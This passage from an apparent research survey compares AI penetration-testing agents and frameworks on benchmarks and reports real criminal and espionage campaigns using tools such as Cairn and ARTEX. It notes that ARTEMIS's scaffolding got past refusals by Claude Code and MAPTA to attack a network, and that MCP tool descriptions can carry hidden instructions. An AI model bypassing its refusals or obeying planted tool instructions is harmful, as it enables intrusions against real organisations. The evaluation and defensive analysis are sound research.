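Still, some evidence suggests that typed tools can work better than a command line. In the PentestGPT v2 study, tools in a fixed format raised a plain agent's XBOW score by 14 points. *CortexCTI* (2026) reports a larger effect on a defensive task, answering questions about known cyber threats. On one type of question, an agent with a command line and written guidance scored 0.699 out of 1, while the full system, which had typed tools instead of a command line, scored 0.923.

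Neither comparison directly shows what a tool server adds to a hacking agent. The PentestGPT v2 change combined a selection of tools with a stricter format, so the gain could come from either. In the defensive study, typed tools exposed official links between database entries, which may explain some of the advantage. That study also tested looking up facts in a database, which is very different from breaking into a system.

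### The STRIATUM-CTF experiment

*STRIATUM-CTF* (Hugglestone, Chacko and colleagues, 2026) describes a hacking agent built at Florida State University from Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Claude Desktop application and six MCP servers. Some servers offered typed functions for analysing programs, and another let the model run general commands. The server layer rejected requests in the wrong format, such as those with a network port number outside the permitted range.

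To test how much the agent depended on written instructions, the researchers selected 15 capture-the-flag challenges and prepared four sets of documentation. The smallest contained only definitions of the servers and tools. The second added lessons from earlier sessions, and the third instead added a step-by-step method with templates for different kinds of weakness. The largest combined all the material and added guides to using it.

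The agent attempted each challenge three times with each set, for a total of 180 runs. Each run could last up to an hour. The operator told the model to continue about every ten minutes but gave no hints.

| Documentation | Tokens | All 15 challenges (45 runs) | Six challenges with mixed results (18 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool definitions only | 591 | 77.8% | 44.4% |
| With lessons | 12,865 | 82.2% | 55.6% |
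| With templates | 17,253 | 84.4% | 61.1% |
| Everything | 36,001 | 86.7% | 66.7% |

The success rate rises with each larger set, but the differences are not statistically significant (p = 0.71). If documentation had no effect, chance would produce differences at least this large about 71% of the time. The agent solved nine challenges in every run, so only the other six could show a difference. On those six, the gap between the smallest and largest sets is 22 percentage points, which is also not significant with only 18 runs per set.

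Most of the overall gap comes from one memory-corruption challenge, which the agent solved three times with the largest set and never with the others. Without that challenge, the success rate is 83.3% with the smallest set and 85.7% with the largest.

Documentation helped most when the right approach wasn't obvious from the tools themselves. One challenge required the agent to infer a PIN from tiny differences in how long a program took to respond. Without the templates, the agent used a program analysis method that can't detect such differences, and it failed every time. With the templates, it succeeded in two of three runs, but with the largest set it succeeded in only one of three. On a cryptography challenge, the agent succeeded three times with the smallest set and once with the largest.

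The agent had already won a live student competition in November 2025, scoring 215 points, ahead of human teams with 205 and 200. More than 30 teams had registered, and 22 solved at least one challenge. The result is impressive for a general-purpose model with publicly available servers, but it was a single event with a narrow margin.

None of this shows whether MCP made the agent better, because the agent used the same servers in all 180 runs and in the competition. Hugglestone and colleagues acknowledge this. They also didn't record individual tool requests, so they can't report how often the servers caught a faulty one. They did notice a different problem, in which a server accepted a valid request but never returned an answer, using up the rest of the hour.

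The experiment they propose next would show much more clearly what a tool server adds. Agents would attempt the same challenges twice with the same programs installed, running them once through typed MCP tools and once through a plain command line. The researchers would repeat this with a leading commercial model and an open-weight model, and record every request.

### Does written know-how help?

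*When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same 180 runs to study Agent Skills, which are packages of written instructions that an agent can load for a particular kind of work. Such packages raised success rates by an average of 16.2 percentage points in SkillsBench, an earlier benchmark of 84 tasks. In the hacking experiment, the result with the largest set of documentation was 8.9 points higher than with tool definitions alone.

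Chacko and colleagues call this a null result. The 95% confidence interval runs from −6.8 to +24.6 points, so the documentation may have done slight harm or helped more than the average package in SkillsBench. The effect on token use is clearer, since the largest set used 61 times as many tokens as the smallest.

Chacko and colleagues' explanation is that good feedback from tools can replace written instructions. When an agent receives a clear, structured result within seconds, it can find and correct its own mistakes. If this is right, instructions should matter more in fields where feedback is slow or vague. Skills should also help more when the agent receives raw command-line output, but the experiment did not test this. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that most of the challenges were easy enough for the model to solve without instructions.

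*CortexCTI* provides a counterexample from defensive work. Adding written guidance to typed tools raised the score on one type of question from 0.550 to 0.990, though it lowered the score on another type from 0.980 to 0.900. Without guidance, the agent sometimes searched the wrong way and got matches that looked valid but were irrelevant. Well-formatted results don't help when the agent has asked the wrong question, which was also the difficulty with the PIN challenge in the STRIATUM-CTF experiment.

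### Servers that do the model's work

The case for a real gain in ability is stronger for small models, which can often describe an attack correctly but fail to carry it out through tools. *PentestChain* (Patel and Almaiah, 2026) cites earlier research in which typed tools recovered much of the performance lost this way.

PentestChain puts most of the hacking knowledge into the server, which has a table of 41 entries that matches known services with existing attack modules. If the server finds a match, it selects the module without using a model. Otherwise, it uses a model to suggest a module and checks that the module exists. A small open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, running on the user's own computer, is enough for the remaining tasks, such as labelling and ranking results.

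On the older practice systems tested so far, PentestChain had no measured model fees and took about 22 minutes per run. But a success that comes from the table reveals very little about the model, and the small model must handle any weakness the table doesn't cover without its help. *PentestMCP* (2025), by contrast, is a library of MCP servers for tasks such as scanning and exploitation, and the developer must design the agents and their workflow.

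A server can also impose limits that a plain command line lacks. PentestChain scans only addresses on a list that is fixed when it starts, and it records every request. STRIATUM-CTF restricts its scanning tools in a similar way. These measures protect an honest operator from a model that picks the wrong target, but an attacker who runs the server can change the list.

The operator has to trust the server as well. Patel and Almaiah describe a malicious copy of an MCP server for email that worked normally through many versions before an update began sending every outgoing message to an outsider. Tool descriptions can also contain hidden instructions, which reach the model before it calls any tool. Evaluators who want to test with the public servers that attackers use therefore need to isolate those servers from their own systems.

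## How much does the framework change a model's score?

To measure what a framework adds, researchers have to change only the software around the model. On web-hacking tasks, the best specialised frameworks have beaten a general coding agent using the same model by about 5 to 12 percentage points, but many others did worse than the coding agent. The software made a bigger difference on a large real network, where an agent has to work for hours.

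### Thirteen frameworks on one model

Peng and colleagues ran the widest of these comparisons, and two general coding agents outscored most of the specialised frameworks. Every program used the same model, DeepSeek v3.2, and attempted 22 XBOW tasks twice. Easy tasks earned two points, medium tasks three and hard tasks five, for a maximum of 130 over both runs.

| Software | Score out of 130 |
|---|---|
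| CTFSOLVER | 88 |
| LuaN1aoAgent | 83 |
| XBow-Competition | 77 |
| SickHackShark | 77 |
| Kimi CLI (general coding agent) | 72 |
| Claude Code (general coding agent) | 69 |
| Tinyctfer | 68 |
| CyberStrikeAI | 55 |
| Five other frameworks | 32 to 54 |
| VulnBot | 27 |
| PentestGPT | 18 |

The same model scored almost five times as high with the best framework as with the worst, but most of that range is below the scores of the general coding agents. CTFSOLVER scored 16 points higher than Kimi CLI, while PentestGPT scored 54 points lower. The test used a community modification of PentestGPT's original three-module design, not the current release.

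Two of the frameworks run on top of general coding agents that were also tested alone, which gives a cleaner estimate of what the extra software adds. XBow-Competition, which gives Kimi CLI a library of skills, scored five points more than Kimi CLI alone, which is what solving one hard task once is worth. Tinyctfer, which gives Claude Code a fixed procedure, scored one point less than Claude Code alone.

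Peng and colleagues spent four months reading the logs to find out why so many frameworks did badly. Some discarded information the model needed. H-Pentest kept only the latest 6,400 tokens, so it lost earlier findings. Its three planners also gave the agent conflicting advice. Other frameworks misled the model with reference material. When the researchers removed the reference library from six frameworks, three improved, including Cruiser, whose score rose from 42 to 57, and LuaN1aoAgent, whose score rose from 83 to 90.

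CTFSOLVER first explores the website, then starts several agents at once, each with a different suggestion, and stops when one succeeds. Peng and colleagues describe this as closer to several independent agents than to a team. Part of CTFSOLVER's lead may therefore come from making more attempts.

### A stronger plain agent

How useful a framework looks also depends on which general agent researchers compare it with. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran three unmodified coding agents with GPT-5, twice each, on all 104 XBOW tasks. Codex solved 70 tasks in each run, OpenCode solved 57 and 54, and Pi solved 58 and 46. None of the three has special security features, yet their average scores differ by up to 18 tasks.

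Dhakal and colleagues then compared Codex's results with the published scores of two specialised frameworks that had used similar models, PentestGPT v2 and MAPTA. MAPTA divides the work among a coordinator, agents that run commands, and an agent that checks whether an attack worked.

| Model | Codex, average run | Codex, solved in either run | Specialised framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.3% | 77.9% | MAPTA: 76.9% |
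| GPT-5.2 | 79.8% | 88.5% | PentestGPT v2: 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% | none |

MAPTA scored 9.6 points higher than an average Codex run, and PentestGPT v2 scored 5.2 points higher. In PentestGPT v2's own evaluation, its lead over a plain agent was much larger, at 31 points, because that agent solved only 54% of the tasks with GPT-5.2. If the two tests are comparable, Codex gets about 26 of those 31 points without a security framework.

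The tests are only roughly comparable because Dhakal and colleagues did not run MAPTA or PentestGPT v2 themselves and had to repair about 40 of the old tasks. Spending limits and reasoning settings also differed.

Two versions of detailed security instructions lowered Codex's average from 70 tasks to 61 and 64, and both cost more to run. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5.5 added 25 points, far more than any framework in the comparison did. The spending limit rose from $0.75 to $5 per task at the same time, but GPT-5.5 solved 89 tasks for $0.75 or less each.

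### ARTEMIS on a university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, used a university's computer science network with about 8,000 machines, a much larger target than the XBOW tasks. Ten professionals each received $2,000 to spend at least ten hours searching it for weaknesses. The researchers then tested several existing agents and their own framework, ARTEMIS, on the same network.

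ARTEMIS has a supervisor that keeps notes and a task list and starts other agents, up to eight at a time in this study. A separate component writes instructions for each agent's task, and another tries to reproduce every reported weakness before ARTEMIS submits it. When the supervisor decides it has finished, ARTEMIS summarises the work, clears the model's text and starts a new session, so the system can continue for many hours.

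Each valid weakness earned one to eight points for severity, plus points for how hard it was to find and exploit. An entrant who confirmed a weakness without exploiting it received a small deduction.

| Entrant | Model | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | – | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS | Several models | 9 | 95.2 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 4 | 38.6 |
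| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The ARTEMIS version with several models came second, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Its supervisor switched between models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while the other agents used Claude Sonnet 4. The three GPT-5 rows show the effect of the software more directly. ARTEMIS scored 38% more than Codex and 2.7 times as much as CyAgent, the agent that comes with the Cybench exercises. ARTEMIS's working agents are a modified version of Codex, so its lead over Codex comes mostly from the supervision, the checking and the longer running time.

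Changing the models inside ARTEMIS added 42 points, a larger effect than changing the software around GPT-5. Lin and colleagues attribute the gain to Claude Sonnet 4's greater knowledge of security. However, each set-up ran only once, and the university's IT staff knew about the test and let through activity they would normally have blocked.

The researchers also ran ARTEMIS on Cybench and set its result beside those of CyAgent, most of which came from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

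| Scaffold | Model | Cybench tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 48.6% |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 45.9% |
| CyAgent | Claude Opus 4.1 | 38% |
| CyAgent | Claude Opus 4 | 38% |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 35% |
| CyAgent | o3-mini | 22.5% |

Only GPT-5 appears with both scaffolds. The two percentages match 18 and 17 solved tasks out of 37, so the difference is probably a single task. Lin and colleagues attribute it to chance. They had expected no real gain, because ARTEMIS helps a model plan and keep going but does not add to its knowledge of security.

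ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as high as CyAgent on the university network, but on Cybench it gave GPT-5 no apparent advantage over CyAgent. Short tasks can hide the benefit of scaffolds built for long ones, as they also did in the PentestGPT v2 experiments.

The tools in a scaffold also limit what it can find. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious weakness through a graphical interface, which ARTEMIS could not operate properly. With hints, ARTEMIS found this weakness and three others it had missed, so its main difficulty was recognising them.

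### Finding many weaknesses instead of one flag

A professional penetration test should find as many weaknesses as possible, but a capture-the-flag task ends with the first success. *From Controlled to the Wild* (Conde, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested agents on three practice web applications in which specialists had listed 108 weaknesses. It compared two open-source frameworks, Strix and PentAGI, with Claude Code, and ran each set-up three times on each application.

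The researchers used two basic measures. Recall is the share of the known weaknesses that the agent found, and precision is the share of its reports that were correct. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both are high, so an agent can't get a good score by reporting everything that looks suspicious. All three programs ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one part of the test, which gave these differences in percentage points:

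| Comparison | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code minus Strix | +16.8 | +18.8 | −14.2 |
| Claude Code minus PentAGI | +4.4 | +1.5 | +11.5 |
| PentAGI minus Strix | +12.4 | +17.3 | −25.7 |

Claude Code, a general coding agent, had a significantly higher F1 score, the overall measure, than the specialised framework Strix (p = 0.014). Its lead over PentAGI, the other specialised framework, could be due to chance (p = 0.36). Claude Code was also the fastest and cheapest set-up in the study.

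Strix's advantage was precision. About 95% of its reports were correct, compared with 81% for Claude Code and 70% for PentAGI. When Conde and colleagues combined the findings of three runs, Strix's recall nearly doubled and few false reports accumulated. It then scored higher than any other set-up on a measure that gives precision more weight. A company that has to check every report might therefore prefer Strix, but false alarms matter less to an attacker who needs only one way in.

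The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of framework. PentAGI's F1 score was 10 points higher with Claude Sonnet 4.6 than with GPT-5.4, although with only three runs the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

The three programs weren't tested in exactly the same way. Only Claude Code's instructions described its role as a security expert. PentAGI writes one long report, so the researchers used language models to split it into separate findings. The researchers caution against using the results as a definitive ranking.

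### Where the frameworks fail

An overall score doesn't show where a model failed. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models separately on five stages of a penetration test, using 12 practice systems and expert-written solutions. Each model received the correct result of the previous stage, so an early mistake could not affect its later scores.

The models did best at repairing faulty attack code after seeing an error message, averaging 0.60 out of 1. They scored 0.55 at ruling out weaknesses that did not apply to the system. They did much worse at collecting possible weaknesses (0.29), deciding which to try next (0.25) and writing attack code that worked (0.26). These scores come from different measures, so they give only a rough idea of which stages are harder. When deciding what to try next, models often judged each weakness by itself and overlooked that one had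 to come before another.

Yang and colleagues then ran three frameworks from start to finish, all with GPT-4o and the same information about the target. They also tested a simple pipeline that always performs the five stages in order. Each of the four programs attempted each system three times, for 36 attempts in all.

| Software, all with GPT-4o | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| PentestGPT, with experts carrying out its suggestions | 39% |
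| PentestGPT, automated | 31% |
| Fixed pipeline | 31% |
| VulnBot | 6% |
| PentestAgent | 3% |

VulnBot and PentestAgent let the model plan the whole test, and the model often skipped a stage or did it superficially. The fixed pipeline prevented this and did as well as automated PentestGPT. To measure how much improving the stages would help, the researchers replaced the pipeline's results with the experts'. A correct list of weaknesses raised the success rate from 31% to 50%. Correct filtering raised it to 53%, and correct priorities raised it to 67%. In the remaining third of attempts, the model had the correct targets and order of attack but still could not write working attack code.

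The ranking of frameworks doesn't hold in other tests. PentestGPT did far better than VulnBot here, but in the comparison by Peng and colleagues, VulnBot scored 27 points and PentestGPT 18. The two studies used different models, targets and versions of PentestGPT, so a framework's rank in one study is weak evidence of how well it would do with another model.

The eight-point difference between the first two rows of the table also raises the question of how much of a result comes from the person using the tool. In 2024, PentestGPT still depended on a person to carry out every step. In *Towards Automated Penetration Testing*, Isozaki, Shrestha and colleagues (2024) noticed that the user in one PentestGPT demonstration had solved some problems without its help, such as working out that a firewall was blocking a tool. They wrote strict rules for what people could do and tested PentestGPT on 13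 practice machines. It completed 65 of 152 steps with Llama 3.1 405B and 52 with GPT-4o. Neither model gained full control of any machine without failing a step, though current agents perform far better.

### Do better models need less software?

Studies of programming agents suggest that the framework matters less as models improve. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) compared different frameworks with the same model on 500 programming tasks. The choice of framework changed the success rate by 19.4 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by only 3.8 with the newer Claude Sonnet 4. With Claude Opus 4.5, two frameworks had the same outcome on 93% of the tasks.

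*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports an even smaller effect for three recent models and three scaffolds on 642 programming tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The scaffold had more effect on token use. For example, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with the most efficient scaffold and 2.6 million with another.

The XBOW results suggest the same. The original PentestGPT helped GPT-4 a good deal but did not help GPT-5.2, and Codex with GPT-5.5 solves more than 90% of the tasks without a security framework. ARTEMIS is the main evidence against assuming this always holds, because its advantage appeared on a task that took many hours. No one has yet repeated that experiment with late-2026 models, which can work for much longer without help.

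### Unequal budgets and refusals

An agent that keeps trying longer usually solves more, so a comparison can reflect persistence as much as skill. Dhakal and colleagues capped every coding agent at $0.75 per task, but OpenCode and Pi gave up earlier than Codex and cost about $12 per run, compared with $27.71 for Codex.

Two OpenCode runs cost $23.86 in total, less than one Codex run, and between them solved 67 tasks, compared with 70 for the Codex run. At similar cost, Codex's lead shrinks from about 15 tasks to three. The 15-task gap is more useful to someone who will run each agent once, and the three-task gap to someone with a fixed budget. Higher spending doesn't explain MAPTA's lead over Codex, since MAPTA's run cost less, at $21.38.

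Running times differed even more in the ARTEMIS study. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, of which the researchers counted ten, while Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours. Being able to keep working is a real advantage of ARTEMIS. A much simpler program that restarted Codex whenever it stopped might provide some of the same benefit, but the researchers didn't test one.

Refusals can distort a comparison between frameworks. Claude Code and MAPTA refused to attack the university network, and Lin and colleagues recorded no findings for either. ARTEMIS used the same underlying models without any refusals, which the researchers attribute to its scaffolding and instructions.

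A score of zero correctly describes what Claude Code will do when given that request, but it is wrong as a measure of what the model can do. METR calls this kind of failure spurious, because an attacker may get past it by changing the instructions or the software. Rising scores over a year and a half can also look like progress in ability when the newer model has merely stopped refusing. Evaluators can avoid both mistakes by reporting refusals separately from failed attempts. They can also test a version of the model without the usual safeguards, if its developer provides one.

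### Public tasks, few runs and home advantage

Dhakal and colleagues put a new random flag in each task to limit the advantage of having seen public tasks in training. A model could not repeat a memorised flag, but it could still remember how to reach the flag. XBOW's tasks also contain a marker so that AI developers can exclude them from training data, but this works only if developers do so and nobody publishes solutions without the marker.

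Memorised solutions raise scores and can also make frameworks look more alike, because a model that has memorised a solution needs no help with planning. They can also exaggerate the progress from one model to the next, since the solutions have had more time to enter the newer model's training data. Yang and colleagues included one weakness with no public documentation, and none of the tools identified it. This is a reason for concern about public tasks, but we can't tell from a single weakness whether the tools failed because it was undocumented or because it was hard.

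Small samples cause another kind of error. If an agent's true solve rate is p, its score on n randomly chosen tasks will typically be off by about

√(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error is 4.5 percentage points for a solve rate of 70% on 104 tasks, and about eight points for 47% on 37 tasks. Comparing two agents on the same tasks removes part of this error because both face the same mix of easy and hard tasks.

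Agents' results also vary from run to run. Codex solved 70 tasks in each of its two GPT-5 runs, but only 59 were solved both times, and another 22 were solved in just one run. Pi's two runs differed by 12 tasks, more than the 10-task gap between MAPTA and Codex, so a single run is weak evidence for a difference of that size.

A tool has an advantage when its developers run the test, even if they are careful and honest. They know its settings, can fix its bugs and may have developed it on similar tasks, while they usually run competing tools with default settings. The ARTEMIS researchers, for example, designed a second version of their scaffold after studying how one of the strongest professionals worked on the university network, so that version's results on the same network would partly reflect this preparation.

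*PentestEval* has six authors, two of whom, Gelei Deng and Tianwei Zhang, had also worked on PentestGPT, which did best among the frameworks in their test. PentestGPT did worst in the test by Peng and colleagues, who had no part in developing it. The authors' connection to PentestGPT may not explain the difference, but it makes the independent result more valuable. Most of the researchers who compared Strix, PentAGI and Claude Code work at the security company Ethiack, but none of the three programs is an Ethiack product.

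### Cochise as a common reference

Many of these problems would be easier to spot if every study included the same simple agent and published its logs. *Cochise* (Happe and Cito, 2026) presents an agent built for this purpose. The agent has 630 lines of code, few enough for a researcher to read in full. By the same count, the core of PentestGPT has 1,822 lines, excluding the coding agent it runs on, and the core of CAI has 9,100.

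Cochise has a planner and an executor. The planner keeps a tree of tasks, an idea taken from PentestGPT, and chooses the next one for the executor. The executor runs commands on a separate machine inside the practice network and returns a summary. Cochise then discards the executor and starts a new one for the next task, so old errors and long tool outputs don't pile up in the model's context.

The agent's code and logs stay on another computer that the model can't reach, so a model that behaves unexpectedly can't alter the record of what it did. Researchers can also keep the practice network offline, since only the computer that runs the planner has to contact the model.

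The software records every prompt, reply, command and result, along with the number of tokens and the cost. It also labels each use of the model by purpose, such as choosing a task or recovering from an error. Readers can then check whether a run ended in a refusal, a planning mistake or an exhausted budget, and whether two agents had similar resources. Happe and Cito published a collection of logs and a program that replays them without running any commands. This helps researchers who can't run the practice network, which needs at least 32 gigabytes of memory.

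They tested Cochise on GOAD, the five-machine network from the PentestGPT v2 study, with five runs per model.

| Model | User accounts taken over per hour | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8 ± 8.2 | $1.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.8 ± 20.1 | $21.35 |

Each model took over the entire network in three of its five runs. Claude Opus 4.7 was more than twice as fast on average, but each model's results varied by about half their average. Even with the same simple agent, five runs give only a rough estimate of the difference between models.

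Cochise doesn't solve the problem of public tasks, because GOAD has been available for years. It also can't show the most a model can do. Happe and Cito present Cochise as a reference point for other designs, so a new framework would have to beat it with the same model and budget to show that its extra code is useful. They expect models to need less and less scaffolding, although smaller models may still benefit from it.

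A minimal agent may still need help with long tasks. In early trials on GOAD, an even simpler programming agent broke into the network but did not get much further. Happe and Cito link this to its lack of long-term planning. They now recommend harder practice networks, with active defenders and fewer weaknesses, because GOAD leaves little room to measure further progress.

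## What have attackers done with these tools?

Attackers have used public frameworks to break into real organisations, and the evidence has become much stronger since August 2026. In August 2025, it was mainly posts on criminal forums. Investigators have since recovered logs, control panels and transcripts from attackers' own servers. Most of these records show familiar kinds of attack, carried out faster and against more targets at once.

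### Forum posts about HexStrike AI

In September 2025, shortly after Citrix disclosed serious weaknesses in its networking products, Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were discussing how to exploit these weaknesses with the tool server HexStrike AI. The posters claimed that it cut the time needed to under 10 minutes.

Check Point had found forum posts but no break-in that it could trace to HexStrike AI. No outsider timed an attack, and people on such forums may exaggerate to impress others or to sell something. It's also unclear whether the 10 minutes covered a whole attack or only the time a person spends starting one. SC Media and Infosecurity Magazine nevertheless presented the attacks as fact in their headlines.

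Firmer evidence came more than a year later. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) lists HexStrike AI, ARTEX, Cairn and CyberStrikeAI among the frameworks that attackers have used. McCarthy and Ramati work for Wiz, a cloud security company that investigates such intrusions. Their list confirms that attackers use HexStrike AI, but not that it works as quickly as the forum posts claimed.

### PentestGPT and the first Cairn reports

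In August 2026, Cisco's research group Talos reported that intruders it tracks as UAT-10147 had used PentestGPT. This is better evidence than forum posts because it concerns actual intrusions, but it doesn't show how much PentestGPT contributed. Anyone who runs the current version also has the coding agent it is built on, which did about as well on its own in a small test by the developers.

A month later, the company Gambit Security reported on criminals who were breaking into online marketplaces. It found signs of Strix, Cairn and the general-purpose agent Hermes on a server the attackers had used. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) explains that this report prompted the security company NorForge to search the internet for similar servers. Many of these programs have a web page for controlling them, and some operators had left theirs open to anyone.

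Cairn was one of the most neglected tools. It treats an attack as a general problem with a starting point and a goal. Its agents post each discovery to a shared board, where other agents can read it and a human operator can add hints. An open control panel can therefore reveal the targets, instructions, weaknesses found and sometimes stolen passwords.

### Cairn against 19 organisations

*Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026), by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an espionage campaign that used Cairn. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Mirko Zorz, 2026) reports that Chinese-speaking attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations in August and September, and gained access or took data at ten of them.

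Seven of the targets belonged to the semiconductor and advanced manufacturing supply chain, three worked in defence or defence policy, and four worked in human rights and civil society. Unit 42 concluded with "moderate confidence" that the campaign collected intelligence for China. It thinks one operator or a small team ran the whole campaign, and at one point they tried to break into 19 organisations within two weeks.

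Some operations lasted 20 minutes and others more than 50 hours. The operator often typed little more than a web domain and a one-line goal. In one case, Cairn logged access to more than a million records of a trade union's members. In another, it obtained dozens of valid passwords at an industry standards body.

Such logs are better evidence than a forum post because the attackers weren't writing them to impress anyone. They can still be wrong, since a language model may record a success it hasn't achieved.

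The success rate is high but uncertain. Ten of 19 organisations is 53%, but EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) notes that the researchers couldn't link every operation to a particular target. If all 25 operations had different targets, the rate would be 40%.

Unit 42 concluded that AI had increased the volume and coverage of the attacks but not their complexity. The agents relied on weak passwords, badly protected cloud services and old, publicly documented flaws.

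### Cairn against 1,200 online shops

The control panels that NorForge found belonged to a different kind of attacker. Snorre considers more than 20 of the panels likely to be malicious, and the people running them all seemed to be motivated by money. The largest group, of 14 panels, contained more than 1,100 attack projects in Chinese. The attackers apparently wanted lasting access to shops and payment systems that they could make money from later.

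News reports give somewhat higher totals. According to EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, a single operator used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites in the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia, starting on 25 September. The agents breached sites belonging to more than 100 companies, but Reuters couldn't determine whether they stole any data.

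Arghire (2026), in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations*, counts at least three other attackers who were using Cairn, with aims that included financial theft.

The criminals succeeded against about one target in 12, a much lower rate than in the espionage campaign. They worked through a long list of shops, while the spies chose a few organisations, let some operations run for more than two days and retried difficult targets with a stronger model. The definition of success also differs, since Unit 42 counted both unauthorised access and data theft. The lower rate therefore doesn't mean that the criminals had worse software.

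### Do the reported costs add up?

Two cost figures have circulated for the attacks on shops. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) gives an estimate of about $5 per project, while IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) gives $50 for breaching a company's site. At first sight, they differ by a factor of ten, but they fit together once the failed attempts are included:

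1,200 projects × $5 = $6,000

$6,000 ÷ 100 breaches = $60 per breach

Both counts are rounded minimums, and 120 breaches would give exactly $50, so the $50 figure could be the average cost of a breach, including the failures before it.

Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026) suggests another interpretation, since it gives about $50 as the cost of only "some" successful intrusions. If 100 successes cost $50 each, they would account for $5,000 of the same $6,000 total. The other 1,100 projects would then have cost about 90 cents each, which is possible if the agents quickly gave up on most sites.

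The figures are consistent, but that doesn't show they are right, because they describe the same campaign and probably come from the same research. A project also isn't quite the same as a site, because an operator can start several projects against one site. Server rental, preparation of the list of shops and the operator's time would add to the cost.

Even so, $6,000 is very little for 1,200 attempts. The same amount would have paid only three of the professionals in the ARTEMIS study, who examined a single university network.

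Some attackers don't pay for the models they use. Sabin (2026), in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*, describes an Amazon report on criminals who used ARTEX to steal access to AI models and then used that access for further attacks. The victim's bill can be large, and TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers* puts the fraudulent AI charges after a breach at the hosting company Railway at $740,000. High model prices therefore discourage only attackers who have to pay them themselves.

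### The first ARTEX attacks

ARTEX appeared in July 2026 and was linked to attacks within weeks. It turns a goal in ordinary language into tasks for several agents, which can use models from many companies. Its developer said it was for authorised testing and took down the original code in October, but copies remained in circulation.

One early victim was the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD), whose volunteers search for security weaknesses and warn the owners. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) relays DIVD's account of an attack on its network in September. The agent went from first access to full control of a system in 12 minutes, made more than 450,000 requests and produced 2,500 scripts.

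DIVD is one of the few victims to have described an attack publicly, so its account doesn't depend on a company that sells protection. Unlike the usual attacks on old and familiar weaknesses, this one used two zero-day flaws, which the software's makers don't yet know about. The case shows considerable skill if the agent found the flaws itself, but mainly speed if the operator supplied them.

In October, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) reported that an attacker had taken data from South Korean financial institutions. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) later put the number of people affected at about 67,000.

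The size of another case is less clear. Microsoft attributed an attack on customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service to Storm-0940, a group linked to the Chinese state. The FBI notice connects ARTEX with this attack and states that it "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer accounts. However, Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprinted a version of the notice six days after its release that mentions only "attempted sign-ins" to those accounts. Some of these attempts may have failed, so it is safer to describe the accounts as targeted than as compromised.

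### Vapor Panda: nine victims or 140?

CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes the largest known campaign to use a public framework. Vapor Panda is the security company's name for a Chinese hacking group it has followed since 2021. In the 11 days from 17 October, the group used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries, telephone companies, and American defence, nuclear and pharmaceutical firms.

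The number of successful break-ins depends heavily on what counts as success. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike confirmed that the group remained active after breaking into nine organisations, where it installed a backdoor. The group also tried passwords at 12 or more others.

*China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) reports a far higher figure. CrowdStrike told Kapko that about 70% of the targets were either confirmed victims or showed signs that gave it moderate confidence in a successful intrusion. The article's headline gives this as 140 compromised targets.

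| Campaign | Targets | Reported successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cairn, espionage | At least 19 organisations | 10 with access or data taken | 40–53% |
| Cairn, online shops | More than 1,200 sites | More than 100 companies | About 8% |
| ARTEX, Vapor Panda, confirmed further activity | More than 200 organisations | 9 | Under 5% |
| ARTEX, Vapor Panda, including moderate confidence | More than 200 organisations | About 140 | About 70% |

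The last two rows describe the same campaign, yet one success rate is more than 15 times the other. Both could be right. An attacker can break in and do nothing more for weeks, so nine is probably too low a count of intrusions. But 140 includes an unknown number of cases that CrowdStrike hadn't confirmed. The safest conclusion is that the group deeply compromised at least nine organisations and may have entered many more.

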